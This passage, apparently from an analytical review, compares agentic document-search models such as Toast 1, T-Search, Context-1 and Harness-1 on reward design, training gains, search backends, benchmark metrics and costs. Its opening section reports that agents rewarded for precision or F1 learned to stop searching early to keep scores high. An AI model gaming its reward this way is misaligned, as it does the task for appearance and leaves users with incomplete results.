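T-Tech rewarded T-Search only for recall. The company had also tried rewarding precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and F1, an average of precision and recall. Both led the agent to search too little, because the easiest way to keep precision high is to stop early with a few results that are likely to be relevant.

Context-1 and Harness-1 nevertheless use a version of the F score. It has a setting, β, that makes recall count for more:

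Fβ = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

Suppose that a question has six relevant documents. A thorough agent returns 30 documents, five of them relevant, and a lazy agent returns two, both relevant:

| Reward | Thorough agent | Lazy agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F score, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| F score, β = 2 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| F score, β = 4 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.33 |

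Only the ordinary F1 score favours the lazy agent. Chroma first weighted recall 16 times as heavily as precision (β = 4), then lowered this to four times (β = 2) as the model improved. Harness-1 also used β = 2. Mixedbread's metric, nDCG, should be fairly safe from this problem too, because irrelevant chunks don't lower the score if they come after all the relevant ones.

*Post-training open-weight models for large-scale code search* (Yu and Phillips, 2026) describes another way to use precision. Applied Compute, where Yu and Phillips work, trained a code-search agent with the search company turbopuffer. In one task, the agent has to find a set number of programs that use a certain design. Its reward is the number of correct finds divided by the number it claims or the number it was told to find, whichever is larger. If it is told to find six programs and returns two, both correct, it gets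 a third of the full reward.

Most of these companies also reward the search itself. SID rewards speed. Chroma gives credit for relevant documents the agent found, even if it later deleted them, because otherwise the agent could end up running only one or two broad searches. Jiang and colleagues add a bonus for using several kinds of tools. When they left it out, the agent searched constantly and neglected its list, and recall stalled at about 0.53 instead of 0.60. T-Tech keeps the reward simple and uses the harness to require at least five searches before the agent can move to another stage.

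The Harness-1 result partly supports Mixedbread's decision to reward the search path. Counting the tools an agent uses is simpler than Mixedbread's method, in which a language model judges whether the agent chose its tools and queries well. None of the rivals' experiments tests such a judge.

### What the same base model can gain from training

T-Search and Toast 1 were trained from the same base model, so T-Search's results suggest what training might have added to Toast 1. The base model returned 41.5 per cent of the relevant chunks in its first ten results, averaged over seven English and Russian benchmarks. Training it to imitate a larger model raised this to 49.0 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 56.0 per cent. Merging three runs raised it to 61.3 per cent.

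T-Tech's model gains 14.4 points over its base model when single runs are compared. T-Tech advertises a gain of 19.8 points, but that compares three merged runs with a single run. On BrowseComp-Plus the gain is 21.7 points, and about half of that came from reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement probably comes from the model learning to work in T-Tech's harness.

Training doesn't always help this much. NextTokenAI used the same base model for NextSearch-1-S, an agent that researches questions on the live web. Across four of its five benchmarks, the trained model averaged 0.642 and the base model 0.641. Changing the search backend raised the trained model's average to 0.738. Training clearly improved results on the fifth benchmark, which requires large tables of information, but that benchmark had only 20 tasks.

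Toast 1 could therefore owe a lot to its training or rather little.

### The missing test with other search engines

T-Tech has published another experiment that Mixedbread hasn't, in which it kept the agent fixed and changed only the search backend. These are T-Tech's results, as the percentage of relevant chunks among the first ten:

| Search backend | BrowseComp-Plus | English synthetic questions | Average of seven tests |
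| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 39.5 | 66.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 51.7 | 54.7 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 65.4 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B with a reranker | 75.0 | 62.7 | 62.9 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the gap between the best and worst backends is 36 points, compared with 30 points between the best and worst of the ten models that T-Tech ran once each on a single backend. T-Tech had prepared T-Search for different engines and devoted a quarter of the imitation examples to this.

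Mixedbread says that Toast 1 works without trouble with other backends, but T-Search's results suggest that performance could still drop a lot with a poorly suited one. The results also suggest that the worst choice depends on the documents, since BM25 came last on BrowseComp-Plus and first on the synthetic questions.

### Why the scores can't be lined up

Context-1 scores 0.87 on BrowseComp-Plus in Chroma's report and 0.50 in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from how they score the agent. Chroma's tables seem to give the share of questions for which it returned a document containing the answer, while Jiang and colleagues measure the share of all relevant documents that it returned. The two measures should give the same score on LongSeal, which has one relevant document per question, but Context-1 still scores 0.65 in one report and 0.56 in the other.

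Toast 1's scores use yet another metric, nDCG@10. If a question has six relevant documents and an agent returns four of them, all at the top, its recall is 0.67 and its nDCG@10 is 0.78. On BrowseComp-Plus, T-Search has a recall of 0.65 with one run and Toast 1 has an nDCG@10 of 0.80, so the two agents could be much closer in performance than those scores are.

T-Tech and Mixedbread both tested GLM-5.2, which allows a rough comparison of their agents. The BrowseComp-Plus results favour Toast 1, since a single run of T-Search beats GLM-5.2 by 2.3 points of recall, while a single run of Toast 1 beats GLM-5.2's best setting by 0.146 in nDCG@10. On questions from SealQA, though, T-Search leads GLM-5.2 by 5.9 points and Toast 1 leads it by only 0.026. The metrics, harnesses and search engines also differ, so these leads don't establish which agent is better.

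Scores from the same table are much safer to compare. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 has an average recall of 0.764, Harness-1 has 0.730, GPT-5.4 has 0.709 and Context-1 has 0.603. Even these scores are not fully comparable, because the frontier models ran in Context-1's harness, and the paper reports that the newer harness adds about four points for the same model. If GPT-5.4 gained as much, it would score higher than Harness-1.

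Chroma found a larger effect. In its standard harness, Chroma gives every model a small context and asks it to delete passages. GPT-5.2's score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 0.82 to 0.94 when Chroma gave it a context of 200,000 tokens and removed the deletion tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score hardly changed. The GPT-5.2 result is a good reason to test GPT-5.6 Sol again outside Mixedbread's harness.

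Sol did badly on LongSeal in Mixedbread's test, with a best score of 0.617. When Jiang and colleagues tested the older GPT-5.4, it returned the right document for 82 per cent of the questions. They allowed it 30 documents, so it may have ranked many of the right ones low, but Mixedbread's harness may also have led Sol to stop searching too soon. Chroma also noticed that some of LongSeal's supposedly misleading documents contain correct information, so an agent can lose points for a good answer.

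Another problem is that each agent's maker compared merged results from several runs with single runs of larger models. Toast 1 and T-Search each merged three runs to get their best scores, and Context-1 merged four. SID-1's 84 per cent probably comes from four as well, since Rumpf and Dauncey's chart puts a "4x" version in first place and a single run about level with GPT-5.1. On LongSeal, merging raised Context-1's score from 0.65 to 0.79, still below the 0.85 that GPT-5.2 reached with one run.

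### Open weights make rivals easier to test

Jiang and colleagues could test Context-1 themselves because Chroma had released its weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. T-Tech and NextTokenAI released their models' weights under the same licence. Jiang and colleagues published the code for Harness-1 and said they would release the weights. SID offers access to its model through a waitlist, and Baseten's *SID 1* lists the model on a hosting service.

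A hospital or law firm can run Context-1 or T-Search on its own computers and keep its documents there. With Toast 1, it has to send passages to Mixedbread. The open models need suitable hardware and someone to maintain them. For a company that has both, T-Search is the most direct alternative to Toast 1, since it has the same base model and works with any search backend. T-Tech recommends using T-Search only with its official harness.

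Most open agents still depend on another company's base model. *Project Greenhouse* (Jedidi, 2026) aims to build fully open models for agentic search without one. So far it has produced a reranker, trained from scratch on a handful of GPUs, but no search agent.

### Competition from larger companies

Databricks, whose questions Mixedbread used to test Toast 1, has trained its own search agent. *KARL* (2026) describes how Databricks used reinforcement learning on a mixture of search tasks, such as finding every item that fits a description or calculating with figures from tables. Models trained on the mixture did better on new tasks than models trained for a single benchmark. Nobody outside Mixedbread can tell whether Toast 1's training data was as varied.

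Mistral's *Introducing Agentic Search* appeared on 20 August, a week after Toast 1. Instead of training a specialised model, the French AI company gave general-purpose models five tools for searching a collection and for opening, navigating and reading documents. On OfficeQA Pro, the share of correct answers rose from 6.3 per cent with one search to 51.9 per cent with the tools. Codex with Mixedbread Search had reached 64.4 per cent in March, before Toast 1 existed, but with a different model writing the answers. Most of the benefit over plain search may therefore be available without a specialised model, though Toast 1 should still be cheaper and faster than a large model with the same tools.

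Microsoft is a more direct competitor. On 17 November it released a preview of Microsoft Retriever 1, an agentic search model for Foundry IQ, its service for searching company data. Microsoft advertises "sub-second" searches that are more than six times faster than before, and a third fewer input tokens for the agent that uses the results. Customers don't have to index their documents again.

A search that takes less than a second would be at least eight times faster than Toast 1's median search. But Microsoft's searches may be simpler, and the two companies haven't tested their models on the same questions. Customers who already keep their data with Microsoft may care more about convenience than about the scores.

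### Newer frontier models

Mixedbread's tables don't include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which have all come out since August. Mixedbread doesn't appear to have released a successor to Toast 1. SID was already training SID-2 in May.

The newer models probably search better than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but updates don't always improve search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't beat Sonnet 4.5 on any of Chroma's nine tests, and on LongSeal it scored 0.75, down from Sonnet 4.5's 0.82. In T-Tech's tests, GLM-5.2 averaged 52.0 per cent, two points below GLM-5.1. Those were small updates, and a larger gain in general ability could well improve search too. On OfficeQA Pro, where Sol already beats Toast 1, a model better than Sol would widen the gap.

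If the newer models searched in the same way as their predecessors, Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about eight times as much as a single run of Toast 1 on BrowseComp-Plus, down from 13 times for Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol would cost about three times as much, down from 8.3 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the price of cached input fell in proportion to the model's other prices.

A new test would be cheap. At the costs in Mixedbread's tables, running Toast 1 once on all 1,217 questions from the three retrieval benchmarks would cost about $47, plus $12 in search fees if it made ten searches per question. A frontier model as expensive as Opus 5 at high effort would cost about $730, including search fees. Neither figure includes the cost of indexing the documents.
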